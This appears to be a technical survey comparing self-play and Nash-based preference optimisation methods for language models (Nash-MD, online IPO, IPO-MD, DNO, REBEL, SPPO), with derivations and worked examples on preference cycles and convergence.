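# Comparing self-play and Nash-based alignment methods: DNO, REBEL, IPO-MD and their relatives on common benchmarks

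## Preferences as a game and the update these methods share

Preference training is a stage in making a chat model. A person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training then makes responses like the winner more probable. Self-play and Nash-based methods, which took shape in 2023 and 2024, treat this task as a two-player game in which each player submits a response and the preferred response wins. The same language model plays both sides. The best-known of these methods are Nash-MD, SPO, DNO, REBEL, SPPO and IPO-MD, and new variants such as *S-SPPO* (2026) still build on the same game. All of them developed from an older method, and most of their formulas are small changes to it.

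### Training with a reward model

Here x is a prompt, y is a response, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers x with y. Researchers call the model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

The older recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a score r(x, y). Their data are comparisons, so they need a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

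P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean a coin flip, and a lead of one point means a win 73% of the time. Fitting consists of minimising −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the dataset. Developers then train the policy to earn high scores, minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y sampled from π

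Here π_ref is the reference policy, the fixed model that training starts from. The KL term is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the responses that π generates, and τ, which many papers write as β, sets its weight. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on responses like those in its training data, and a policy trained without the penalty tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

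The same paper introduced DPO, which removes the separate reward model. The penalised problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. It is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. But the equation can also run backwards, to give the score in terms of the policy: r(x, y) = τ log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + τ log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores, and in a difference between two responses to one prompt the Z(x) terms cancel. What remains is the log-ratio difference:

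h(y, y') = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − log(π(y' | x) / π_ref(y' | x))

This number measures how much training has raised the log-probability of y relative to y'. The DPO loss for a winner y and a loser y' is −log σ(τ h(y, y')). Minimizing this loss is ordinary supervised learning on a fixed set of pairs.

This convenience has a drawback, because the DPO loss constrains only the gap between two responses. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a small example. The reference policy splits all its probability between y₁ and y₂, so it never produces y₃. The dataset holds one comparison, in which y₁ is preferred to y₂. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once y₂ has probability zero, even if most of the freed probability has gone to y₃, which does not appear in the data. The penalised reward objective prevents this because any probability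 on y₃ makes the KL term infinite.

### What a single score leaves out

A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Zeng and colleagues describe three annotators who rank three answers from best to worst, one as y₃, y₁, y₂, another as y₂, y₃, y₁, and the last as y₁, y₂, y₃. Two out of three prefer y₁ to y₂, two out of three prefer y₂ to y₃, and two out of three prefer y₃ to y₁. No set of scores can produce these majority preferences, because preferences that follow from scores cannot form a cycle.

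A slightly less symmetrical case shows what the fit does instead. Take three answers to one prompt:

P(A ≻ B) = 0.7, P(B ≻ C) = 0.8, P(C ≻ A) = 0.6

Suppose the dataset holds equally many comparisons of each pair. The Bradley-Terry fit then reproduces each answer's average win rate against the other two, which is 0.55 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.40 for C. A and B therefore get the same score, and C's score is about 0.4 lower. The fitted model predicts that A beats C 60% of the time, when in fact C beats A 60% of the time. If the dataset had no A–C comparisons, the fit would combine A's 0.7 win rate against B with B's 0.8 win rate against C and predict that A beats C 90% of the time. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that the best-fitting scores depend on which policy generated the pairs, whereas the true probability that one response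 beats another does not.

Ranking by average win rate is a voting rule called the Borda count, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proves that Bradley-Terry scores reproduce its ranking. Even when preferences contain no cycle, this rule can fail to choose the option that beats every other in pairwise votes. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people out of five rank red over green over blue, and the other three rank blue over red over green. Blue beats each rival by three votes to two, but red has seven pairwise wins in total to blue's six, so training on scores favours red.

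Munos and colleagues treat whether individuals have circular preferences as an old, unresolved dispute, and rely more on aggregation across people as a source of cycles. Aggregating consistent rankings could not produce the probabilities for A, B and C, however. A consistent ranking can satisfy at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so across a group of consistent people the three probabilities sum to at most 2. Here they sum to 2.1, so some of the judgements must come from an inconsistent source, which could be a language model used as an annotator.

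### The game and its solution

The alternative is to drop the scores and work directly with the preference function P(y ≻ y' | x), the probability that y beats y' for prompt x. The function only has to satisfy P(y ≻ y' | x) = 1 − P(y' ≻ y | x). For two policies, P(π ≻ π') is the average of this probability over prompts and over the responses each policy generates.

Munos and colleagues turn this into a game. One player chooses π and receives P(π ≻ π'); the other chooses π' and receives the rest. The payoffs always sum to one, which makes the game constant-sum. Its solution is the policy whose worst match-up is as good as possible:

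π* = argmax over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π')

Every policy wins exactly half the time against itself, so no policy can have a worst-case win rate above one half. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that some policy, called the Nash policy, achieves one half, so no other policy beats it more than half the time. It is also called the minimax winner or von Neumann winner, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) identifies it with a rule from voting theory, Fishburn's maximal lotteries (1984). Some methods add a KL penalty to each player's payoff for moving away from the reference policy, which changes the solution.

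For A, B and C, the Nash policy plays A with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 1/3. In a three-way cycle each answer's weight is proportional to the margin over 50% in the match between the other two. B beats C by 0.3, C beats A by 0.1 and A beats B by 0.2, which gives weights in the ratio 3 : 1 : 2. To check the result, let each answer play against this mixture, counting a match against itself as 0.5:

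A wins 1/2 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.7 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.5

B wins 1/2 × 0.3 + 1/6 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.8 = 0.5

C wins 1/2 × 0.6 + 1/6 × 0.2 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.5

Every opponent's policy is some mixture of the three answers, so it wins exactly half the time against the equilibrium policy. Policies that use only the top-scoring answers, A and B, do worse. Always answering A loses to C 60% of the time, always answering B loses to A 70% of the time, and an even split between A and B loses to A 60% of the time. C has the lowest score but gets a third of the probability in the equilibrium policy because it is the only answer that beats A.

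A Nash policy need not be a mixture. In the colour example, it always chooses blue. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if one reward function explains all the preferences, the Nash policy is the one that maximises that reward. Aiming for the Nash policy therefore loses nothing in that case. It does take more work, because a win rate needs at least two responses to the same prompt, while a reward model can score a single response.

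### One model on both sides

The textbook way to solve such a game is to train two policies against each other, each with a no-regret algorithm. A no-regret algorithm is an update rule whose average payoff over many rounds approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. With language models, training two policies this way would require holding two large networks in memory and would bring the instability of adversarial training.

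Swamy and colleagues proved that a single network can play both sides of the game by training against itself. The game is symmetric because P(y ≻ y') = 1 − P(y' ≻ y). If both players start from the same policy, each response therefore has the same payoff for both, and they make the same update. By induction, they remain identical after every round.

Their algorithm, SPO (Self-Play Preference Optimization), gives each response a reward equal to its expected win rate against the current policy πₜ:

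rₜ(x, y) = E[P(y ≻ y' | x)], with y' sampled from πₜ

In practice one samples several responses to a prompt, compares each with the others and uses the share of wins. This is a single number per response, just like a Bradley-Terry score, but it changes as the policy changes. C's reward is 0.43 against a policy that picks among A, B and C at random, and 0.6 against a policy that always answers A. (Swamy and colleagues put preferences on a scale from −1 to 1, which doubles the reward differences.)

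Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small discrete problems and simulated robot control, and left language models to later work. When the combined preferences of three groups formed a cycle, SPO learned the Nash policy almost exactly, while the reward-model baseline typically settled on a single option far from it. When they randomly flipped some of the preference labels, SPO matched the baseline on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others, plausibly because a fitted reward model averages out noise.

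They also caution that ordinary RLHF or DPO, if repeated with fresh samples and frequent refitting, may reach the Nash policy on average. Knowing that a method uses a Bradley-Terry loss is therefore not enough to tell which policy the whole repeated procedure reaches.

### The shared update

Given the reward rₜ, the next policy should win more often without moving too far from the previous one:

πₜ₊₁ = argmax over π of E[rₜ(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ πₜ), with y sampled from π

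This is the RLHF objective with two substitutions. The reward is a win rate against the current policy, and the penalty, weighted by λ, applies to distance from the previous policy instead of the reference policy.

To solve it, write out the KL term and put everything under one logarithm. The objective becomes

−λ E[log(π(y | x) / (πₜ(y | x) exp(rₜ(x, y)/λ)))]

The denominator inside the logarithm is almost a probability distribution. Dividing it by Z(x), the sum over all y of πₜ(y | x) exp(rₜ(x, y)/λ), makes it one. Call the resulting distribution q. The objective then equals λ log Z(x) − λ KL(π ‖ q). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero when π equals q and negative otherwise. So the best choice is q itself:

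πₜ₊₁(y | x) = πₜ(y | x) exp(rₜ(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Each response's probability grows or shrinks by a factor that depends on how often it wins. Game theorists call this rule Hedge or multiplicative weights, and reinforcement learning researchers call it soft policy iteration. SPO, DNO, SPPO and the preference version of REBEL are all built on it, though their notation makes this hard to see. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses η for λ, whereas *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) and *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) use η for 1/λ. A large η therefore means small steps in the first paper and large steps in the other two.

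Here is the exact update on the three-answer example, with λ = 0.1 and a uniform start:

| Round | Probability of A, B, C | Reward of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.53, 0.53, 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 | 0.57, 0.46, 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.70, 0.24, 0.06 | 0.54, 0.38, 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.90, 0.06, 0.05 | 0.51, 0.33, 0.57 |

C's reward is low at first, so it loses probability. As A becomes more probable, C's reward rises. By round 4, C has the highest reward and its probability is about to start increasing.

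Rosset and colleagues prove that each exact update produces a policy that beats its predecessor with a win rate of at least 0.5 + λ KL(πₜ₊₁ ‖ πₜ). Every update in the table satisfies this bound, yet the round 4 policy loses to its best opponent 57% of the time, compared with 53% for the uniform policy of round 1. A policy can therefore beat its predecessor without getting closer to the Nash policy. The convergence proofs for this update apply to the average of the policies from all rounds, and the final policy may keep cycling.

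One obstacle remains before anyone can train a language model this way: Z(x) is again a sum over all possible responses. The remedy is the one from DPO. Taking logarithms of the update gives

log(πₜ₊₁(y | x) / πₜ(y | x)) = rₜ(x, y)/λ − log Z(x)

Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. Write the same equation for a second response y' to that prompt, subtract, and the constant disappears:

h(y, y') = (rₜ(x, y) − rₜ(x, y')) / λ

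with h now measured from the previous policy. The table allows a check. Between rounds 1 and 2 the log-probability of A rose by 1 relative to C, and the reward gap of 0.1 divided by λ = 0.1 is also 1. An intractable update has become a regression target for pairs of responses. DNO and REBEL train on versions of this pairwise equation, while SPPO keeps the equation for single responses and replaces log Z(x) with a constant.

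### Three questions to ask of any method

Methods with the same mathematical update can still differ in almost everything that determines a benchmark score, so it helps to ask the same three questions about each.

A method's loss may target the maximiser of a Bradley-Terry score, the Nash policy of the plain game, or the Nash policy of a game with a KL penalty. The loss in the training code determines which target applies, and it can differ from the loss derived in the paper. Rosset and colleagues, for example, derive a loss with win-rate targets but run their experiments with a DPO-style loss on selected pairs.

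Rosset and colleagues distinguish three ways of obtaining the pairs. Offline training uses a fixed dataset and never samples from the model. Purely on-policy training samples from the latest model, updates at once and does not reuse the data. Batched on-policy training samples a large batch once per iteration and then takes many gradient steps on it. The difference matters because rₜ is a win rate against the current policy, while old pairs measure success against an earlier one. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes another risk of offline data, which is that a policy can drift to bad responses outside the dataset while its loss stays low. Pairs may also include gold responses written by a stronger model.

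The theory takes P as given, but in an experiment the annotator determines P. Wu and colleagues used PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, and Rosset and colleagues used GPT-4. The choice of annotator changes the solution of the game as well as the noise in the labels. If an annotator preferred A to C 60% of the time, rather than C to A, the cycle would vanish and the Nash policy would always answer A.

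## Nash-MD, online IPO and IPO-MD: losses tied to a fixed reference model

The shared update penalises distance from the previous policy, so over many rounds a model can drift far from where it started. Nash-MD, online IPO and IPO-MD limit this drift by adding a penalty to the game for distance from the reference policy. Nash-MD came from reinforcement learning and IPO from supervised regression, but with the right sampling both have the same target policy.

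### The penalised game

Munos and colleagues give a player who chooses π against an opponent π' the payoff

P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π' ‖ π_ref)

A penalty for each player's distance from the reference policy is subtracted from its own payoff and added to its opponent's, so the two payoffs still sum to one. The penalty has the same motivation as in RLHF, and it also guarantees that the game has exactly one Nash policy.

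That policy is the best reply to itself. Finding the best reply to a known opponent is the penalised problem from the DPO derivation, with the win rate as the reward, so the Nash policy satisfies (leaving out the prompt x)

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ)

Here π* appears on both sides, so the equation can be used to check a solution but doesn't give one directly. For the answers A, B and C, with a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the solution is 0.48, 0.28 and 0.24. Without the penalty, it was 0.50, 0.17 and 0.33, so the penalty has moved the policy closer to uniform. Always answering A beats this policy 53% of the time, but it incurs a penalty of 0.11, so it loses in the penalised game.

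### Nash-MD

Nash-MD (the letters stand for mirror descent, the family of algorithms that includes the multiplicative update) trains the current policy against a blend of itself and the reference policy:

m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−β) π_ref(y)^β

This is a geometric mixture, which multiplies probabilities instead of averaging them, so a response is likely under m only if it has reasonable probability under both policies. The weight β runs from 0 to 1 and is unrelated to the penalty weight that many DPO papers call β.

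In the version that Munos and colleagues analyse, the policy is a table with one probability per response. Each round computes

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ mₜ(y) exp(P(y ≻ mₜ)/λ), with β = τ/λ

The mixture is both the opponent and the starting point for each step. If λ grows on a set schedule, the KL distance from the Nash policy to the latest policy is at most 8/(τ²(T+1)) after T rounds. This bound applies to the latest policy itself, so storing and averaging old models is unnecessary. With a fixed λ, the bound from the same proof only falls to about 2/(λτ).

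A language model needs a version that works from samples, which Munos and colleagues call Nash-MD-PG, for policy gradient. It draws one response y from the current policy and an opposing response y' from the mixture, asks the preference model for P(y ≻ y'), and moves the parameters in the direction

∇log π(y) × (P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)))

Following the gradient ∇log π(y) makes y more probable. The bracket is positive when y wins by enough to outweigh the penalty for its distance from the reference policy. Subtracting 1/2 reduces noise in the gradient estimate without changing its average.

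Unlike the tabular version, Nash-MD-PG takes a single gradient step instead of solving a full maximisation, and it tunes β separately from τ. At β = 0 the opponent is the current policy, which is self-play. At β = 1 the opponent is always the reference policy, so the result is a best response to the reference policy, and some other policy may well beat that response.

### Offline IPO

Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues introduced identity preference optimisation (IPO) in 2023 as an alternative to DPO for fixed datasets. Suppose a policy μ generated the responses in the dataset. IPO maximises the win rate against μ, minus τ KL(π ‖ π_ref). The solution has the same form as before, except that the opponent is known:

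π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ μ)/τ)

In terms of the log-ratio difference, measured from the reference policy, this means h(y, y') = (P(y ≻ μ) − P(y' ≻ μ))/τ. A dataset does not contain these average win rates, only a winner and a loser for each pair. The IPO loss reaches the same solution from that information:

(h(winner, loser) − 1/(2τ))²

To see why, suppose y beats y' with probability P. The target for h(y, y') is +1/(2τ) when y wins and −1/(2τ) when it loses, which averages to (P − 1/2)/τ. With τ = 0.1, the average targets for the three answers are h(A, B) = 2, h(B, C) = 3 and h(A, C) = −1. No policy can meet all three, because h(A, B) and h(B, C) must add up to h(A, C). If the data cover all pairs evenly, the least-squares fit is h(A, B) = 0 and h(A, C) = 1, and the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16.

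A and B tie again, with C last, as they did under the Bradley-Terry fit. Dropping the Bradley-Terry model is therefore not enough to reach a Nash policy, because offline IPO still ranks responses by their average win rate against whatever produced the data. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives an explicit formula for the IPO solution that separates the effect of the sampling policy from that of the reference policy.

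The squared loss does change how strongly training pushes h. If one response always wins, the DPO loss keeps falling as h grows, whereas the IPO loss is smallest at h = 1/(2τ) and rises beyond it.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises this as a single target for every pair, too large when the responses are close and too small when one is clearly better. The criticism applies when each pair has only one label. With repeated labels or a preference model's probabilities, the average target is (P − 1/2)/τ, which does depend on how clear the preference is. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) identifies a different limitation, which arises because h is measured relative to the reference policy. With τ = 0.1, the target is a shift of 5 in log-probability. If the reference policy favours the losing response by 10, a perfect fit still leaves that response more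 probable than the winner.

### Both responses from the current policy

Online IPO keeps the squared loss and changes the source of the pairs. For each prompt, Calandriello and colleagues sample two new responses from the current policy and have a trained preference model estimate P(y ≻ y'). They then compute the loss for both possible outcomes and weight each by its probability. Up to a constant, the result is

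(h(y, y') − (P(y ≻ y') − 1/2)/τ)²

The gradient treats the two samples as fixed data. Otherwise, training could lower the loss by shifting the samples towards pairs the model already fits.

Since μ is now π, a policy at which the expected gradient is zero must satisfy π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ). This is the condition for the Nash policy of the penalised game. IPO therefore has the same solution as the game when the model being trained generates the responses to be compared, even though IPO was designed for fixed datasets and its derivation involves no game.

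Calandriello and colleagues also show that the two methods agree at every step on average, and not only at the solution. The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−(2/τ) × (P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − τ h(y, y')) × (∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y'))

Swapping y and y' changes the sign of both brackets, so the two responses contribute equally on average. When samples come from π, the average of ∇log π(y) is zero, so any term that does not depend on y drops out. Apart from a positive factor proportional to 1/τ, the average descent step is therefore the gradient of the win rate against the current policy minus τ KL(π ‖ π_ref). Self-play, which is Nash-MD-PG with β = 0, follows the same gradient.

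The individual updates still differ. Nash-MD-PG changes the probability of y and uses y' only as an opponent, whereas online IPO raises one response and lowers the other. Calandriello and colleagues compare two estimates that use the same bracket, one with ∇log π(y) alone and the other with half the difference of the two gradients. The second estimate is the average of two quantities with the same distribution, so its variance can never be higher. They give a condition under which it is lower, and that condition in fact guarantees a reduction of at least half. The saving costs no extra responses or judgements. (The one-sided estimate in this comparison includes a penalty term for y' that Nash-MD-PG omits, so the result applies to a close relative of that algorithm.)

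### Both responses from the mixture

IPO-MD uses the same loss again but draws both responses from the geometric mixture m. At β = 0 it is online IPO. At β = 1 it is IPO on pairs from the reference policy. Its solution is the best reply to the mixture,

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ m)/τ)

and Nash-MD-PG with the same β and τ has the same solution. The reason is easiest to see with one quantity, G(y) = P(y ≻ m) − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which is a response's win rate less its share of the penalty. Nash-MD-PG moves along the covariance between ∇log π(y) and G(y) over responses from the current policy. IPO-MD moves along the covariance of the same two quantities over responses from the mixture, times a factor proportional to 1/τ. If G is equal for all responses, both covariances are zero and both methods stop.

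Away from that point, the directions differ whenever β is above zero, because IPO-MD gives more weight to responses that are more likely under the reference policy. A real network may also be unable to make G equal everywhere, in which case the two methods can converge to different policies.

Calandriello and colleagues' gradient for IPO-MD needs a correction. Their proof assumes that ∇log π(y) averages to zero over samples from the mixture, but this holds only for samples from π. In the tabular case, the average equals the mixture's probabilities minus the policy's. The covariance form keeps the missing term. Their result about shared solutions does not depend on the error.

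With β above zero, the trained policy is no longer the Nash policy of the original penalised game. Raising its equation to the power 1 − β and multiplying by π_ref(y)^β gives

m(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp((1 − β) P(y ≻ m)/τ)

So the mixture, and not the trained policy, is a Nash policy, and its game has the larger penalty τ/(1 − β). For the three answers with τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the solutions are:

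| β | Trained policy (A, B, C) | Mixture (A, B, C) | Penalty in the mixture's game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48, 0.28, 0.24 | 0.48, 0.28, 0.24 | 0.100 |
| 0.125 | 0.49, 0.28, 0.23 | 0.47, 0.29, 0.24 | 0.114 |
| 0.5 | 0.50, 0.31, 0.19 | 0.42, 0.33, 0.26 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | no finite value |

At β = 0.125, the value that did best in both DeepMind papers, the difference from the Nash policy is small but can be measured. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, ran Nash-MD with this weight on small simulated games and found that it approached the Nash policy quickly, then levelled off short of it. The single-step version, Nash-MD-PG, converged only when the penalty was large.

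In IPO-MD, the sampling policy both selects the pairs for the regression and acts as the opponent. Zhou and colleagues also give a more general loss that separates these roles by drawing y and y' from one distribution and a third response y'' from another. The target for h(y, y') becomes (P(y ≻ y'') − P(y' ≻ y''))/τ, averaged over y''. These targets are consistent with one another, so a sufficiently flexible policy can fit them all exactly. The solution then depends on the distribution of y'', while the choice of pairs affects only how training reaches it.

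### Sampling the mixture one token at a time

Sampling exactly from m would require computing a normalising constant, which is a sum over all possible responses, so Munos and colleagues instead mix the two models' predictions one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, they add (1 − β) times the current model's logits (its unnormalised log-probabilities for the next token) to β times the reference model's, convert the result to probabilities and sample a token. Calandriello and colleagues use the same procedure for IPO-MD.

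Mixing token by token gives a different distribution from the exact mixture, because each position has its own normalising constant, which depends on the tokens already written. Suppose both models start with "a" or "b" with equal probability, and "a" ends the response. After "b", the current model continues with "c" 90% of the time and "d" 10%, while the reference model does the reverse. With β = 0.5, the exact mixture gives "a" a weight of √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5 and gives "bc" and "bd" a weight of √(0.45 × 0.05) = 0.15 each. After normalisation, "a" has probability 0.625. The token-by-token method gives "a" a probability of 0.5, because its first-token probabilities don't account for the models' disagreement after "b". It therefore produces openings that lead to disagreement more often than the exact mixture does.

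The approximation does not affect online IPO, which samples only from the current policy. For IPO-MD, the solution is still a best reply to the sampling distribution, but the proof that this distribution is a Nash policy with penalty τ/(1 − β) no longer applies. Munos and colleagues leave open how large the discrepancy is.

### Online DPO has a different stationary point

Online sampling does not turn every pairwise loss into a solver for this game. The DPO loss fits σ(τ h(y, y')) to the probability that y beats y'. Its gradient is zero when, for each response, the predicted and actual win rates match on average over opponents from the current policy. Calandriello and colleagues insert the Nash policy into this condition and get

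P(y ≻ π*) = E[σ(P(y ≻ π*) − P(y' ≻ π*))], with y' sampled from π*

With only two possible responses, this holds only if each wins half the time. If one wins 90% of the time, online IPO settles at h = 0.4/τ and online DPO at h = log(0.9/0.1)/τ, or about 2.2/τ. Both favour the better response, but h is more than five times as large under DPO.

One exception is rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference policy, where the uniform policy solves both problems. Another is when preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model, in which case the ordinary RLHF solution is a stationary point of online DPO.

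Online DPO and online IPO also differ mainly in scale when all responses have similar win rates against the current policy. The slope of σ at zero is 1/4, so online DPO with penalty τ then behaves like online IPO with penalty τ/4. For A, B and C with τ = 0.1, online DPO has a stationary point at about 0.52, 0.19 and 0.29. This is closer to the Nash policy of the plain game than online IPO gets with the same τ, even though DPO assumes there are no preference cycles. Comparing the two losses at equal τ therefore partly compares different penalty strengths.

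### Theory and the trained models

These equivalences apply to the methods' solutions, and the published models may not have been close to one. In their summarisation tournament, Calandriello and colleagues chose τ = 1 for online IPO and IPO-MD but τ = 0.008 for Nash-MD-PG, so IPO-MD and Nash-MD-PG were not training towards the same policy.

The value τ = 1 is also surprisingly large. At the online IPO solution, each response is at most e^(1/τ) times as probable as under the reference policy, a factor of 2.7 here, so the solution's win rate against any opponent is at most 2.7 times the reference policy's. In earlier experiments by Munos and colleagues, the reference policy won 1% of its comparisons with a reward-trained baseline. If it did about as badly against the similar baseline in the tournament, the online IPO solution could win no more than about 3%, yet the online IPO model won 79%.

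Several things could explain the discrepancy. Calandriello and colleagues selected the checkpoint with the highest win rate, and training may not have converged by that point. The code may also average log-probabilities over tokens, or the evaluation may sample at a lower temperature than training did. In any of these cases, the high score reflects a tuned training run and is weak evidence about the Nash policy of the penalised game.

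## DNO, REBEL and SPPO: losses tied to the previous version of the model

DNO, REBEL and SPPO measure the policy's change from πₜ, the model at the start of the current round, rather than from a fixed reference model. The log-ratio difference within each round is h, so after three rounds the difference from the original model is the sum of the three values of h.

The target in each round is the exact update, which (leaving out the prompt) reads

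log(πₜ₊₁(y) / πₜ(y)) = rₜ(y)/λ − log Z

where rₜ(y) is the win rate of y against πₜ. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the usual algorithm for RLHF, could pursue the same target by sampling from the policy while changing it. Rosset and colleagues object that rₜ changes along with the policy, so PPO would have to keep the policy, the reward and an estimate of the average reward up to date all at once. Gao and colleagues add that PPO holds four large networks in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a critic that predicts rewards. Regression is simpler. It consists of sampling some responses, working out what their log-ratios should be after the update, and fitting the policy to those numbers.

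### DNO: cross-entropy on soft targets

As in DPO, a policy implies a reward, here λ log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) plus a constant for each prompt, so the implied rewards of two responses differ by λh(y, y'). DNO fits this difference to the true one, rₜ(y) − rₜ(y'), in the way a classifier fits probabilities. It converts both differences into numbers between 0 and 1:

target z = σ(rₜ(y) − rₜ(y')), prediction ẑ = σ(λh(y, y'))

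It then minimises the cross-entropy −z log ẑ − (1 − z) log(1 − ẑ). The derivative with respect to h is λ(ẑ − z), so the minimum is at ẑ = z. This gives h = (rₜ(y) − rₜ(y'))/λ, which is the pairwise form of the exact update.

DNO's loss has the form of a DPO loss with a soft label z, but here z is σ applied to the difference between the average win rates of y and y', not the probability that y beats y'. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so z cannot exceed σ(1), about 0.73, even when y beats everything and y' beats nothing. Over that range σ is almost a straight line. Near its minimum, DNO's loss is therefore close to a constant plus about one eighth of (λh − (rₜ(y) − rₜ(y')))², which is nearly the same as REBEL's squared error.

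If the policy can fit every pair, the source of the pairs has no effect on the minimiser, so the theory allows responses from a stronger model. The source does affect how much data DNO needs. Rosset and colleagues prove that after training on N pairs, the average squared distance between the learned policy and the exact update is at most of order

C R² log(|Π|/δ) / N

The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities two policies assign to the same set of responses. |Π| is the number of candidate policies, which the proof treats as finite, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. The proof assumes that the exact update is among the candidates (realisability) and that no candidate changes any response's log-probability by more than R.

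The coverage coefficient C compares the policy's error on pairs drawn from the new policies with its error on pairs like those in training. It is large when training missed responses that the new policies favour. Sampling from πₜ keeps C finite because the limit R restricts how far the policy can move in one round, but the worst case is still e^(2R), or about 22,000 for R = 5.

This theorem covers a single round. For the whole run, Rosset and colleagues rely on the proof by Swamy and colleagues that the average of the exact updates approaches the Nash policy. They expect the errors of individual rounds to add to that result but do not prove it. They consider deploying an average of many models unrealistic and propose keeping the model from the round that scores best on validation data.

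### How practical DNO becomes iterative DPO

To compute z, one needs rₜ, an average over many opponents of probabilities that no annotator reports exactly. Rosset and colleagues therefore keep only pairs in which one response is clearly better and set z to 1. The second half of the cross-entropy then vanishes, leaving

−log σ(λ̃ h(winner, loser))

where λ̃ is a rescaled λ. This is the DPO loss with πₜ as the reference policy, and repeating it on fresh samples is iterative DPO. Rosset and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance but call the general algorithm fundamentally different, because its KL term comes from no-regret learning. That is a difference in derivation, and it leaves no trace in the training loss. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, re-implemented the practical algorithm and locate the difference from DPO in how it builds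 preference pairs. They also note that online DPO, in its best-known version, keeps a fixed reference policy, whereas practical DNO resets it every round.

Setting z to 1 needs some justification, since its true value never exceeds 0.73. Rosset and colleagues justify it in two ways. One is to multiply the rewards and λ by the same constant c. This leaves the exact update unchanged, because it depends only on their ratio, but the target becomes σ(c × gap), where the gap is rₜ(y) − rₜ(y'). For a gap of 0.3, the target rises from 0.57 to 0.95 when c = 10.

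Rescaling makes the error bound worse, because the proof converts errors in σ back into errors in reward, and σ flattens as its input grows. With rewards between 0 and c, the same argument puts a factor of 1/(1 − σ(c))² into the bound. This factor is about 14 for c = 1 and about 490 million for c = 10. The margin filter therefore drops close pairs to keep c down. A reward gap of 0.3 reaches a target of 0.95 with c = 10, but a gap of 0.05 would need c to be about 60.

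Rounding 0.95 up to 1 moves the minimiser from h = 3 to infinity. In practice training stops long before infinity, and with a suitable λ̃ it may stop in roughly the right place. With λ = 0.1 and c = 10, for example, λ̃ = 1. The loss gives each pair a weight of σ(−λ̃h), which falls from 0.5 at h = 0 to 0.05 at h = 3, where the update for a gap of 0.3 should end. But the weight depends only on h, so the hard-label loss gives the same weight at h = 3 to a pair with a gap of 0.9, whose update should continue to h = 9.

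The experimental settings weaken this defence. Rosset and colleagues expected the proper λ̃ to be relatively large, but they trained with values of 0.1 and 0.05, and Tsai and colleagues used 0.1. If c is 10, then λ̃ = 0.1 implies λ = 0.01, and the exact update for a gap of 0.3 is h = 30, which is a very large step. If c is 1, the step is moderate, but the true target is 0.57, so 1 is a poor approximation.

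### What the approximation gives up

Tsai and colleagues state that DNO's guarantees do not apply to the practical procedure. The one-round theorem concerns the minimiser of the soft loss. With hard labels, a single pair has no finite minimiser, so how far the policy moves depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, and no result relates that movement to the exact update. The guarantee of beating the previous model also concerns the exact update, so it does not apply either. A policy trained on hard labels may well beat its predecessor, but only an experiment can establish that.

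The rewards also change meaning. As written, the practical algorithm estimates rₜ by counting each response's wins against the other candidates for the same prompt. With five samples and one gold response, each sample is compared with four other samples and the gold response, so the estimate is a win rate against a mix of the current policy and the stronger model. In the experiments, GPT-4 instead rates the candidates on a six-point scale. These ratings put all the candidates for a prompt in one order (with ties), so the labels for that prompt cannot contain a cycle, even if the underlying preferences do.

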